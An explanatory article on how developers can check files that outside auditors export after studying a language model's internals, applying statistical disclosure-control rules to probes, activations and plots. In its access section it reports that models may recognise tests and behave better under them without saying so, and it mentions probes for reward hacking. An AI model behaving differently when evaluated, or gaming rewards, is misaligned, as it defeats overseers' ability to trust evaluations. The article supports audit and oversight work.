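# What counts as a disclosive output when auditors inspect model internals

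## What auditors take out of a model and what must stay secret

Output checking is the review of each result for confidential information it could reveal, before the result leaves a controlled environment. National statistical offices do this when researchers work with confidential records in secure data centres, and they use numerical rules to decide what can be released. AI developers now face a similar task because some outside auditors study a model's internals on the developer's servers and want to take their results away.

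In a hypothetical audit, an auditor spends several weeks on a developer's servers investigating whether a language model deceives its users, then asks to take home three files. The first contains a probe, a small classifier that scores the model's internal numbers for signs of deception. The second is a plot of a real customer's message, with each word shaded by how much it raised the probe's score. The third holds 200 activation vectors, which are lists of internal numbers that the auditor recorded while running their own secret test prompts.

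An output is any file an auditor asks to take out of the environment, whether it contains a number, table, plot, vector or text excerpt. It is disclosive if it lets a recipient learn something protected that they could not have learned without it. The developer is the custodian, which means it holds the protected material and controls the environment. A checker, either a person or a program, decides whether each file may leave and needs to know what its numbers represent.

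### From text to activations and logits

A language model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture specifies the calculations to perform, and the weights are numbers, learned in training, that those calculations combine with each input. Anyone who has both can run a copy of the model.

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, in a table that is part of the weights. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a small network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds its result to the vector it received and passes the sum to the next layer. An activation is the vector that a layer computes for one token of one input. It has *d* entries, where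 *d* is called the hidden size. In a model with *d* = 4,096 and 32 layers, a 500-token message produces 16,000 activations, or about 65 million numbers.

After the last layer the software multiplies the final vector *h* by a weight matrix *W* that has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

*z* = *W h*

The entries of *z* are the logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. A standard formula, *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), turns them into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

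Activations and logits change with each input, while weights stay the same. An activation depends on both the weights and the input text, so in principle it can reveal something about either. People can't read this information directly from the numbers, but software can recover some of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from those descriptions. The descriptions revealed user traits, such as gender or occupation, where the context implied them.

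Auditors mostly use activations to compute other things. The simplest kind of probe computes a score *s* = *w* · *h* + *b* from an activation vector *h* of length *d*. The auditor fits the vector *w* and the constant *b* to examples with known answers, and these *d* + 1 numbers are the whole probe. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the company Goodfire, describes a set of related probes that detects when a model earns a high score by cheating at its task. An attribution map, like the shaded plot in the request, is a set of scores for how much each part of an input, or each internal component, contributed to a result.

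A feature is a direction or unit that tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Researchers find features without choosing the concepts beforehand, using an unsupervised method, often a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it responds most strongly, so a feature usually comes with excerpts from those texts.

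### How much auditors get to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for describing what outside evaluators receive. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to work.

Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access. The evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, along with the model's written reasoning, and can also query versions without safety training. AL2 adds grey-box tools, including the log-probabilities of output tokens and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. AL3 is white-box access, with full use of activations, logits and gradients (a gradient measures how a result would shift if some internal number changed slightly). Charnock and colleagues class viewing inner activations as a grey-box method, but list it under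 AL3 rather than AL2. The request above for two hundred vectors would therefore belong to AL3, or to a generous version of AL2.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only black-box access through a programming interface. A small number of government institutes had tried deeper access, such as reading the model's reasoning or internal documents, but grey-box and white-box access remained "highly limited". Charnock and colleagues wrote in the same month that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

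Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for more access because recent models can distinguish tests from real use and may behave better in tests, sometimes with no trace of this in their written reasoning. Good behaviour under black-box testing is therefore weak evidence. Activations can reveal what the written reasoning leaves out. When Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model with probes and a tool that puts activations into words, it found unwritten awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model spelled out.

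The January findings have become dated. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

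The four have different jobs. According to OpenAI text quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, though mainly to help OpenAI's own staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside the company for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests.

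NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, and Mowshowitz came to the same view. Still, outsiders on a developer's premises with a mandate to study its model's internals are no longer hypothetical, and they will eventually want to take material off-site.

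### Five secrets

Both sides of an audit have things to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put this in the language of sets. Let *P*_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*_E what the evaluator requires. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. If the evaluator's private set *P*_E also overlaps with what the owner requires, *R*_M, the problem is mutual. Their inventory is long, and on the developer's side it also takes in training methods, sampling procedures and safeguards. For checking outputs, a workable proposal is to keep five secrets apart:

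- Weights are the costliest. Bucknall and colleagues cite training costs in the tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced models, and they add that developers have reason to guard activations too, to the extent that someone could use them to reconstruct the model.
- Architecture facts include the hidden size and the number and type of layers. They can be single numbers. Developers leave them out of technical reports for competitive reasons, since a better architecture buys more performance from the same computing power.
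- Training data may be expensive to assemble, may contain private or harmful material, and may expose the developer to copyright claims.
- Users' text is whatever people have typed to the model. Bucknall and colleagues discuss user data as an ingredient of training data, but a conversation can be confidential without ever having gone into training. The person it would hurt is neither the auditor nor the developer.
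- The auditor's test prompts are a secret from the developer. If they find their way into training data, later scores on the test mean little. Prompts about subjects such as cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves.

The last item makes checking awkward because the checker usually works for the developer. While checking a file for the developer's secrets, the checker may read the auditor's prompts.

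An output that is harmless for one of these secrets can disclose another. The table below is a proposed assessment of what each of the three files would reveal on its own to a reader who knew none of the secrets beforehand. It also covers two other files that such an audit might produce.

| Output | Weights | Hidden size | Training data | Users' text | Auditor's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
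| Probe, as a list of *d* + 1 numbers | Test first | Disclosive | Unlikely | Depends on the texts used to fit it | Depends on the texts used to fit it |
| Shaded plot of a customer's message | Unlikely | Harmless | Unlikely | Disclosive | Harmless |
| 200 activation vectors from test prompts | Test first | Disclosive | Unlikely | Harmless | Test first |
| Feature direction with example texts | Test first | Disclosive | Disclosive if the examples come from it | Disclosive if the examples come from it | Disclosive if the examples come from them |
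| Accuracy of the probe, as one percentage | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

Anyone who can open a linear probe's file can work out the model's hidden size, *d*, by counting. The probe has one coefficient for every entry of the activation, plus a constant, so a file with 4,097 numbers means that *d* is 4,096. The length of an activation vector also reveals *d*. If the developer has already published the hidden size, as with any model whose weights are free to download, the entry in the hidden-size column changes to harmless, because the reader learns nothing new.

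Unlike the probe, the plot shows the customer's message in full but reveals almost nothing about the model's weights. It has only a few dozen shading values, compared with billions of weights, and those values do not depend on *d* in any way a reader could see. Blacking out the words would protect the customer but remove most of the plot's usefulness. This would not work for the probe, which contains no words.

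The vectors are harder to judge. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse engineer a model, potentially down to its internal parameters. A checker cannot tell whether 200 vectors are enough for that just by looking at them; it has to be calculated. The checker also cannot tell from the numbers which texts produced them. If the auditor had recorded the vectors on customers' messages instead of test prompts, the file would have the same size and format, but the risk to the customers would be quite different. The auditor therefore has to state which texts produced an output, and the checker needs some way to confirm it.

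### Three recipients

The definition of a disclosive output includes a recipient, and recipients differ in what they already know. The most important recipients are the auditor, a regulator and the public.

The auditor in the example has already seen the hidden size and read the customer's message, so strictly they learn nothing new from either file. The 200 vectors do give them something new, in a way, because 819,200 numbers are too many to memorise. Once the auditor has the file at home, they can run any calculation on it unobserved and combine it with earlier exports. They could also lose the laptop that holds it. Charnock and colleagues raise the further concern that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

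A regulator may already have the architecture facts or the power to request them, in which case sharing the probe with it discloses nothing extra. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for whole audit reports: full versions for the company's board and executives and, in some cases, for regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. But a public body that wants to know whether the model deceives people has no obvious need to see a customer's message, and data protection law has its own test of whether a text counts as anonymous. The auditor's test prompts may be safe to share with a regulator but not with the developer.

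The public includes competitors, attackers and people who happen to know the customer. Each reads a file with different background knowledge, and the developer cannot withdraw the file once it is published. An output for publication therefore has to be safe even when the best-informed of these readers sees it. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain to readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are a sensible guard against the misuse of secrecy, but the quoted portion leaves open how to decide whether a given vector or plot is confidential.

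One resulting proposal is that every request should name its recipient and that approval should cover only that recipient. An auditor with permission to take the probe home would have to ask again before publishing its coefficients in a paper.

### Rating access instead of outputs

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) present the Access–Risk Matrix in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published through the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They developed the matrix over three workshops in late 2025, and 39 experts contributed to the work as a whole. Each row is a kind of access, such as sending queries or changing the model's internals, and each column is a kind of risk. The matrix rates each pairing low, medium or high. A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that an attack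 would be significantly harder without it.

Hurel and colleagues rate read-only access to model internals as a high risk for model theft, by which they mean direct copying of the weights and theft of the architectural blueprint. They also rate it as a high risk for accidental exposure, for instance through badly configured cloud storage. They rate it as a medium risk for reconstruction of the model's capabilities, jailbreaks (inputs that defeat the safety training), harmful use and stolen credentials. They rate query access as only a medium risk for theft, since an attacker would have to train an imitation on the model's answers.

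These ratings help a developer decide whether to let an auditor in and how closely to watch them, but they do not help much with the three files. Hurel and colleagues define read access to internals as a single category that covers activations, weights and architecture, so the high rating for theft applies equally to a complete copy of the weights and to one activation vector. A model with a hidden size of 4,096 might have eight billion weights. The auditor's 200 vectors contain about one ten-thousandth as many numbers, none of which is a weight, so the model cannot be copied from that file. It may be possible to work back from the vectors to some of the weights, but the matrix does not cover that possibility.

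The hidden size is a single number and still a secret, so counting the numbers in an output does not settle whether it is disclosive either. The row an output falls under is no better a guide to what it reveals. Hurel and colleagues place logits under query access, which has a milder rating for theft. But Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities, which are computed directly from logits, can be enough to work out the hidden size.

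Hurel and colleagues designed RUSI's matrix to grade arrangements for access, so these limits are not mistakes. They call their ratings indicative and open to reclassification, and they leave access by government regulators out of scope, so the matrix could not have distinguished all three recipients. Problems arise when someone uses it as a rule for exports. The technical controls they suggest against model theft include secure enclaves (protected areas of hardware) and "no-export environments". Taken literally, a no-export environment would hold back both the 200 vectors and the probe's accuracy, which is a single percentage, so the auditor would have nothing to report.

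## The numerical rules for statistical outputs

Statistical offices have numerical rules for the tables, averages and regression results that researchers want to export. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) collects these rules for a UK project that automates part of the checking. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for European statistical offices.

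Most of the rules are about tables. A cell is one entry in a table, and its contributors are the people or businesses whose records go into it. Each cell shows the number of contributors in a frequency table, or the sum of some quantity, such as their sales, in a magnitude table.

### Threshold rule

The threshold rule sets a minimum number of contributors for each published cell. If a region has only one mining company, the region's published mining sales are that company's sales. If it has two, each can subtract its own sales from the total to get the other's. With three companies, the same subtraction gives only the combined sales of the other two. Three is therefore the smallest number that protects every contributor, provided no two of them share their figures.

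If contributors might pool their figures, the minimum number of contributors has to be two more than the size of the pool. Three companies with the same financial adviser would require a minimum of five, because the adviser could subtract their three figures from a total for four companies and learn the fourth company's figure. But Hundepool and colleagues write that a minimum above three "normally does not make much sense", since an office rarely knows how large the pool is. In their example, 99 of the 100 companies in a cell are on the stock market and have to publish their figures, so anyone could subtract those figures from the total to find the remaining company's. To guard against this everywhere, the office would have to suppress every cell with fewer than 101 contributors.

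Most organisations choose a higher number, usually 5 or 10. According to Ritchie's guide, this leaves a margin for error and protects against people who compare similar tables. Five also has a legal basis in the UK. The Statistics of Trade Act 1947 forbids reports that disclose the number of returns when it is below five, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026).

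The threshold of ten has a weaker basis. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, traces its use for research outputs to a secure laboratory at the UK's Office for National Statistics, which raised its threshold from 3 to 10 in 2003. Staff had run simulations, now lost, in which the risk from comparing tables became negligible above about five. They chose ten mainly because it was high enough to avoid questions about that risk and researchers would accept it. Other data centres followed, and Ritchie concludes that ten is "popular because it is popular". Secure facilities in the UK public sector now use thresholds from 3 to 30.

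A higher threshold does not always reduce risk. In the same paper, Ritchie simulated pairs of tables, one covering all residents of an area and the other only homeowners. Subtracting the second from the first gives a table of people who do not own their home. With 500 residents, the share of simulations that exposed no cell of one or two people rose from 5% at a threshold of 3 to 33% at 10 and 52% at 30. Some offices, however, want to hide every count below their own threshold. By that standard, with 5,000 residents, the share that exposed no such count fell from 65% at a threshold of 3 to 31% at 10 and 20% at 30, because a higher threshold makes more counts confidential.

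A better argument for a threshold above three applies when answers can take only a few values. Suppose three people rate their employer from 1 to 5 and the published average is 4.67. The ratings must add up to 14, so they must be 5, 5 and 4. The guide reports that very many statistics have this weakness, but that it diminishes quickly with more people or more possible answers.

### Dominance rules

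A cell can pass the threshold and still come close to revealing one contributor's figure. The guide's example is average earnings in a small village where one resident is a Premier League footballer. In a smaller example, four businesses have sales of 100, 20, 5 and 3. Their total is 128, and the cell passes a threshold of three.

Write the contributions in descending order as *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and the total as *X*. Under the (*n*, *k*) rule, a cell is unsafe if its *n* largest contributors account for more than *k* per cent of the total:

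*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k*/100) *X*

In the example, the largest business accounts for 100/128, or 78%, of the total, so the cell is unsafe under a (1,75) rule but safe under a (1,80) rule. The two largest together account for 120/128, or 94%, so the cell is also unsafe under a (2,90) rule. The Government Analysis Function lists (1,60), (1,75) and (2,90) as examples of values an office might choose.

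With *n* = 1, the rule stops an outsider from using the published total as a close estimate of the largest contribution. If the largest business has at most 75% of the total, the total is at least a third higher than that business's sales.

The *p*% rule is for an attacker who is inside the cell. A cell is unsafe if what remains after removing the two largest contributions is less than *p* per cent of the largest:

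*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) *x*₁

Here the remainder is 5 + 3 = 8, which is below 10% of 100, so the cell is unsafe at *p* = 10, although it would be safe at *p* = 5. Offices typically choose a value of *p* between 5 and 25, according to the Government Analysis Function.

People could estimate the sales of the business that sold 100 by subtracting whatever sales they know from the total. Comparing their estimates shows why the rule removes the second-largest contribution.

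| Who makes the estimate | Calculation | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | 128 | 128 | 28% |
| The business that sold 3 | 128 − 3 | 125 | 25% |
| The business that sold 5 | 128 − 5 | 123 | 23% |
| The business that sold 20 | 128 − 20 | 108 | 8% |

The second-largest business can get closest to the largest one's sales because it has the most to subtract. Its error is the combined sales of everyone else in the cell, *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is the left side of the formula. The largest business can estimate the second-largest's sales the same way, but less accurately: its estimate of 128 − 100 = 28 is 40% too high. If the cell is safe from the second-largest business's estimate of the largest, it is therefore safe from every other business acting alone.

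A (1, *k*) rule does not stop the second-largest contributor from closely estimating the largest contribution. Hundepool and colleagues describe a total of 100,000 in which the two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The cell passes a (1,90) rule because the largest contribution is half the total. But the second-largest contributor can subtract its own 49,000 and estimate the largest at 51,000, which is 2% too high. The *p*% rule with *p* = 10 flags the cell because the remaining contributions total 1,000, which is less than 5,000, or 10% of the largest contribution.

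A (2, *k*) rule would catch it too, but Hundepool and colleagues prefer the *p*% rule because the (2, *k*) rule tends to suppress more than necessary. In their example, the total is 110,000 and the two largest contributions are 52,000 and 50,000. The second-largest contributor would estimate the largest at 60,000, which is 15% too high, so the cell is safe at *p* = 10. The equivalent (2, *k*) rule has *k* = 90.9, which limits the top two to 100,000. They contributed 102,000, so the office would have to suppress the cell. The results differ because the *p*% rule measures the attacker's error against the contribution under attack, while the (2, *k*) rule measures it against the whole total.

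Offices keep *k* and *p* secret because an attacker who knows them can improve the estimate. Suppose everyone knew that an office used *p* = 5, and it published the total of 128. The business that sold 20 would know that its estimate of its rival's sales, 108, was at least 5% too high, and so that the rival sold at most 108/1.05, or about 103.

These rules work only if no contribution is negative, since otherwise subtracting one's own figure from the total no longer gives an upper limit for someone else's. The published number also doesn't show dominance, so the checker has to guess unless the researcher supplies the individual contributions. Ritchie doubts that dominance causes much harm in practice. The attacker must know that it is the second-largest contributor and have a good idea of how small the others are, and competitors of that size probably know more about each other than they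 could learn from a table.

### Residual degrees of freedom and saturated regressions

A regression is a formula that predicts one quantity from others, such as wages from age and education. Researchers publish its coefficients, the numbers that multiply the inputs. These normally reveal nothing about any one person, unless the formula has almost as many coefficients as there are people in the data.

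Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to two people, one aged 30 who earns £20,000 and one aged 50 who earns £40,000. The line is

wage = −£10,000 + £1,000 × age

and it passes through both points exactly. Anyone who knows the two people's ages can calculate their wages. The fitted line has two coefficients, including the constant, and there are two observations, so it has just enough freedom to copy the data.

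Checkers guard against this by requiring a minimum number of residual degrees of freedom, *N* − *K*, where *N* is the number of observations and *K* the number of coefficients, including the constant. The line above has 2 − 2 = 0. The usual minimum is 10, so a regression with 15 coefficients needs at least 25 observations. Like the threshold rule, this minimum is a convention. According to the guide, a regression with no residual degrees of freedom does not by itself disclose a wage, because the reader also needs to know the person's other characteristics.

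A regression can pass this test and still be a table in disguise. That happens when all its inputs are categories and it includes every combination of them, in which case statisticians call it saturated. With two yes-or-no inputs, the formula is

wage = *a* + *b* × male + *c* × white + *d* × male × white

where "male" and "white" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Setting both to 0 leaves *a*, which is the average wage of people who are neither. Setting only "male" to 1 gives *a* + *b*, the average for men who are not white. The other two averages are *a* + *c* and *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. A reader can therefore turn the four coefficients back into a table of four averages. The guide works through such a regression from an exam for output checkers, where the averages were 8.1382, 8.2358, 11.1347 and 11.1154. Most candidates did not notice.

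With 1,000 people in the data, this regression would have 996 residual degrees of freedom. But one of its four groups could still contain a single person, and that group's average would then be that person's wage. A checker who spots a saturated regression should therefore ask for the number of people in each group and apply the threshold and dominance rules, as for any other magnitude table.

### Differencing

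Two outputs that are safe separately can be disclosive together. The guide describes a village of 16 people with average earnings of £49,125. A researcher decides that the highest earner is distorting the result, leaves that person out, and gets an average of £32,400 for the other 15. Anyone who sees both averages can multiply each by the number of people:

16 × £49,125 = £786,000

15 × £32,400 = £486,000

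The difference, £300,000, is the income of the person left out. Both averages pass a threshold of ten, and the researcher had a good statistical reason for producing them.

The same thing can happen through separate requests. An office might publish the turnover of an industry and later receive a freedom of information request for the turnover of all but one of its businesses. Overlapping age bands cause it too, since subtracting a count for ages 15 to 18 from one for ages 15 to 19 gives the number of 19-year-olds. The Government Analysis Function therefore advises offices to stick to fixed categories and regions.

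Raising the threshold helps only indirectly. Tables of 23 and 24 people differ by one person just as tables of 3 and 4 do, but such a small gap is less likely when every cell has to be large. Ritchie's threshold paper argues that no complete solution exists, because someone could construct another table that differs from any given one by a single record, and a checker would need to know every past and future output to rule this out. In practice, checkers compare the outputs they think a reader is likely to combine. Ritchie expects problems mostly within a single research project, because different projects select and clean their data differently.

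### Class disclosure

Some outputs reveal a fact about everyone in a group, so the attacker does not need to single anyone out. In the guide's table of income by education, 20 people have no qualifications. Eight are in the lowest quarter of incomes, 12 are in the next quarter and none are in the upper half. Anyone who knows that a neighbour is in the data and has no qualifications can tell from the table that the neighbour earns less than the median. Statisticians call this class disclosure. Raising the counts to 8,000 and 12,000 would not prevent it. A published maximum has a similar effect, because it shows that nobody in the data exceeds it.

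Whether an empty cell matters depends on what readers already know. Another of the guide's tables, from 2002, shows that none of the 2,624 workers aged 16 or 17 earned less than the minimum wage. The UK had no minimum wage for that age group at the time, so the zero follows from the definitions and discloses nothing. Zeros in a small survey are also usually harmless, because people outside the sample may have the characteristic.

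### Secondary suppression

When a cell fails one of these rules, the office often leaves it blank. If the table has totals, a reader may be able to fill the blank by subtraction. Hundepool and colleagues give the example of a sector whose total production of 56,600 is split into three parts, one of them suppressed. The other two are 47,600 and 8,002, so the missing figure is 56,600 − 47,600 − 8,002 = 998. To prevent this, the office has to hide at least one more cell, a step called secondary suppression. In a larger table, protecting one cell can require hiding up to three others.

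Whether hiding cells protects a table depends on which cells are hidden. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, Linehan and Dineen's guidance for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, shows a table in which the office hides an entire extra row and a reader can still work out every hidden number from the remaining totals.

The second cell hidden to protect an unsafe one must also be large enough. Giessing (2004), in *Methodological Background of Cell Suppression in τ-ARGUS*, describes three millers with turnovers of 300, 20 and 10. Their total of 330 is unsafe under a (1,85) rule because the largest miller accounts for more than 85% of it. The office hides this total and the brewers' total of 15, but a reader can still work out that the two add up to 345. The largest miller accounts for 87% of that sum. The brewers' total would have to be at least 23 to bring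 the share down to 85%.

### When the secret is a set of weights

A checker who uses these rules assumes that an output has independent contributors who can be counted, that the secret belongs to one of them, and that the researcher is honest. Statistical agencies developed the rules for data about people and businesses. Applying them to model weights is a proposal, and the conclusions about models that follow are proposals too.

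An auditor might want to release the average of 200 activation vectors, each recorded on a message from a different user. If the secret is what the users wrote, the checker can count 200 contributors and the threshold rule makes sense. The checker would still have to confirm that the contributors are independent, as statistical offices do. The guide tells checkers to find out whether seven people in a cell belong to one family, and the Government Analysis Function counts companies under common ownership as one contributor for the threshold rule. Checkers could count contributors to the example texts that come with a feature in the same way.

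If the secret is the weights, no count of contributors is a useful test. One developer owns the weights that produced all 200 vectors, so under the common-ownership principle the average has a single contributor and fails. But every other output of the model would fail for the same reason, even a probe's accuracy reported as a single percentage. Counting messages instead gives 200, which passes any usual threshold but doesn't show whether the weights are safe.

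A minimum count can even increase the risk of disclosure. Suppose a tiny model computes *y* = 2*a* − *b* from two inputs, where the weights 2 and −1 are secret. If an auditor releases one record, with *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *y* = 1, infinitely many pairs of weights fit it. If the auditor then releases another, with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *y* = 2, the first weight must be 2 and the second −1. Under a threshold of ten, a checker would refuse the single record, which leaves the weights undetermined, and approve a set of ten that reveals them. Real models have billions of weights and calculations that are much harder to reverse, but additional outputs still give an attacker more information about the same weights, whereas additional people in a table of incomes make each person harder to identify.

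The test for regressions fails in the same way. With 12 varied records from the tiny model, a regression of *y* on *a* and *b* has two coefficients and 12 − 2 = 10 residual degrees of freedom, which is enough to pass. Its coefficients are 2 and −1, which are the secret weights. A statistical office protects the records and reports the coefficients as its findings, but here the coefficients need protection. The test could still help protect the texts used to fit a probe. A probe with 4,097 coefficients would need at least 4,107 examples to pass.

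The dominance formulas also require the secret to be one contributor's amount in a sum, where the other amounts help to hide it. Hundepool and colleagues define disclosure as learning something new about another person or organisation, which covers a developer's weights well enough, but the formulas don't cover them. The weights help to produce every activation in an average but are not one of the amounts averaged, so the second-largest contributor cannot expose them by subtracting its own share. The idea of dominance may have some use for protecting text, because a single user's message could dominate the average if its vector were much larger than the rest. The formulas would still need to change, because activations can be negative.

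Class disclosure carries over better, at least for facts about the architecture. All activation vectors from a layer have the same length, so one vector reveals the hidden size as surely as 10,000 do. If the hidden size is already public, the output reveals nothing new about it, as with the zero in the minimum-wage table.

Differencing is a wider problem for model weights than for incomes. Two tables can expose one person's income only if they cover almost the same people. Any two outputs from a model depend on the same weights, even if different auditors produced them months apart from unrelated prompts. Ritchie suggests that a checker protecting incomes can concentrate on one project at a time, but a checker protecting weights would need a record of everything that anyone has taken out of that model.

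Ritchie explains that output checking does not consider "bad hat" actors, researchers who deliberately disguise confidential data as results. A checker probably could not detect them, and the data centre should have vetted its researchers before letting them in. A dishonest researcher would also gain little from disguising the data, since they can already see it and could, for example, memorise a neighbour's income.

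An auditor who wanted to steal a model's weights could not memorise them and would have to take them out in files, which could include approved outputs. In the hypothetical audit, removing all eight billion weights would take nearly 10,000 files the size of the one holding 200 activation vectors. A limit on total output size would therefore prevent theft of the whole model by this route, but it would not protect a small, valuable part of it. Developers can vet auditors and bind them by contract, much as data centres do, and it may be reasonable to trust them on that basis. Even results that an auditor releases in good faith may be unsafe to publish, however, because a competitor could try to work out weights from them.

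## Sorting outputs into classes and judging exceptions

Suppose a researcher wants to export a table about diabetes and a genetic marker, and one cell contains two men, which is below the data centre's threshold of three. A rules-based checker treats the threshold as a fixed limit and refuses the table. A principles-based checker treats it as a rule of thumb, and either the researcher or the checker may argue against it. Alves and Ritchie use this example in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens* and give three conditions for an exception: the table must not be disclosive, its detail must matter to the research, and the researcher must rarely ask for exceptions.

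The checker can also refuse a table that meets the threshold, for example if the data are sensitive and the patients are easy to recognise. National Records of Scotland has a second, higher threshold for its more sensitive data.

### Fixed limits or rules of thumb

Fixed limits give the same result whoever checks the output. That suits statistical offices, which publish the same tables year after year. Staff need little training, and a computer can do much of the work. At microdata.no, a service that Statistics Norway helped to develop, a computer makes every decision. It blocks any output that no rule covers and starts from a minimum of 1,000 observations for tables. But users get an answer immediately and, according to Alves and Ritchie, like the service.

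A fixed limit stops some harmless outputs and lets through some harmful ones. Griffiths, Greci and colleagues (2019), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs*, point out that offices often publish counts of two or three people with a particular cancer across the whole UK, because those people are almost impossible to identify. Alves and Ritchie describe an example of the opposite mistake, a table showing that 90% of 20 men with diabetes lack a genetic marker. Twenty men would pass a threshold of ten, but the table implies that two of them have the marker.

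More detailed rules might catch such cases. But when Ritchie tried to refine a 17-word threshold rule, it grew to 47 words, needed a specialist to interpret it, and was easy for researchers to dispute.

A rule of thumb can also be stricter than a fixed limit. A fixed threshold has to be high enough to protect people but low enough to release useful results. Where researchers can ask for exceptions, the threshold only has to protect people, so a centre can set it at 10 instead of 3 and consider useful small tables one at a time.

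Many centres that call themselves rules-based unofficially allow exceptions. Alves and Ritchie think this combines the faults of both systems, because researchers cannot predict decisions and every checker needs the skill to handle exceptions.

A 2016 survey of 12 data centres found them evenly split between rules-based and principles-based output checking. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020) reports that by 2020 most European centres claimed to be principles-based, with France an exception. In the UK, the web page *Quantitative Data* lists Northern Ireland as the only exception among the major secure environments for social science and public health.

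### What checking costs

There is little evidence on how much staff time checking takes, and most of it comes from supporters of principles-based checking. The UK's Office for National Statistics, which devised the approach, handled about 2,000 requests in 2010. Five people each spent two or three hours a week on them, or around 20 minutes a request. LISSY, a service for research on income and wealth, processed 73,000 jobs in 2018 with a small staff. It applies simple rules automatically and can pass doubtful cases to a person.

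These figures do not show which approach is cheaper, because one request to the UK office could contain dozens of linked tables. Alves and Ritchie find no solid evidence that principles-based checking is more expensive. They argue that, if centres train their researchers, it should use staff more efficiently than fixed limits or informal exceptions, because skilled checkers can concentrate on the difficult requests. Griffiths and colleagues, who check outputs themselves, write that principles-based checking takes more time and skill than applying fixed rules, which checkers can follow "often without thought".

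Skilled staff are scarce. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) quotes a UK research programme's warning that this shortage is a barrier to expanding secure data centres. The software it describes, SACRO, runs the routine tests while the researcher works and leaves the decision to a person. It does not yet compare an output with earlier ones, so it cannot detect differencing. In trials reported in *Five safes task execution service*, a computer completed simple analyses of synthetic patient data in 21 to 51 seconds, which is negligible compared with a typical manual review.

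Checkers can manage the workload because most requests are routine. Alves and Ritchie sort requests into four types. "Runners" (80–90% of requests) need only simple rules. "Repeaters" (10–20%) need some judgement. "Strangers" (1–2%) are new kinds of output for which an expert must write guidance. "Aliens" are requests the service was never meant to handle, such as individual records or quotations.

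An audit of a model's internals would have a very different mix of output types. Classifying the three files in the hypothetical audit this way is a proposal, but the result is fairly clear. The probe is a stranger. The shaded plot contains a customer's words, and the 200 activation vectors are individual records, so both are aliens. Until checkers have written guidance for the common types, checking costs at statistical data centres are a poor guide to those of an audit.

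Principles-based checking gives the checker the final say, which also creates a conflict of interest in an audit that is mostly absent in a data centre. A statistical office seldom has much at stake in whether a researcher finds that wages rose or fell, but a developer's checker works for the company under investigation and could block a damaging result by calling it sensitive. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI forbids redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it is hard to prove why a checker redacted something. One proposal is to set fixed limits for results that every audit needs, such as a probe's accuracy, and to let someone outside the company hear appeals about the rest.

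### Safe and unsafe statistics

In Ritchie's terms, a statistic is safe if its mathematical form leaves no meaningful risk of disclosure, whatever data it came from. It is unsafe if its form allows disclosure. A checker then has to examine the particular example, which may still be fine to publish. To avoid confusion, trainers use the terms "low review" and "high review" instead, as in Safe Researcher Training's *Statistical disclosure control* (2025).

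A mean is unsafe because it can reveal one person's wage, either through differencing or because the group is very small. A regression coefficient is safe because it summarises a relationship across everyone in the data, and subtracting one coefficient from another does not isolate anybody. Lowthian and Ritchie (2017), in *Ensuring the confidentiality of statistical outputs from the ADRN*, compare tables to tigers, regressions to rabbits, and the checker to a zookeeper who should spend more on the tigers' cage.

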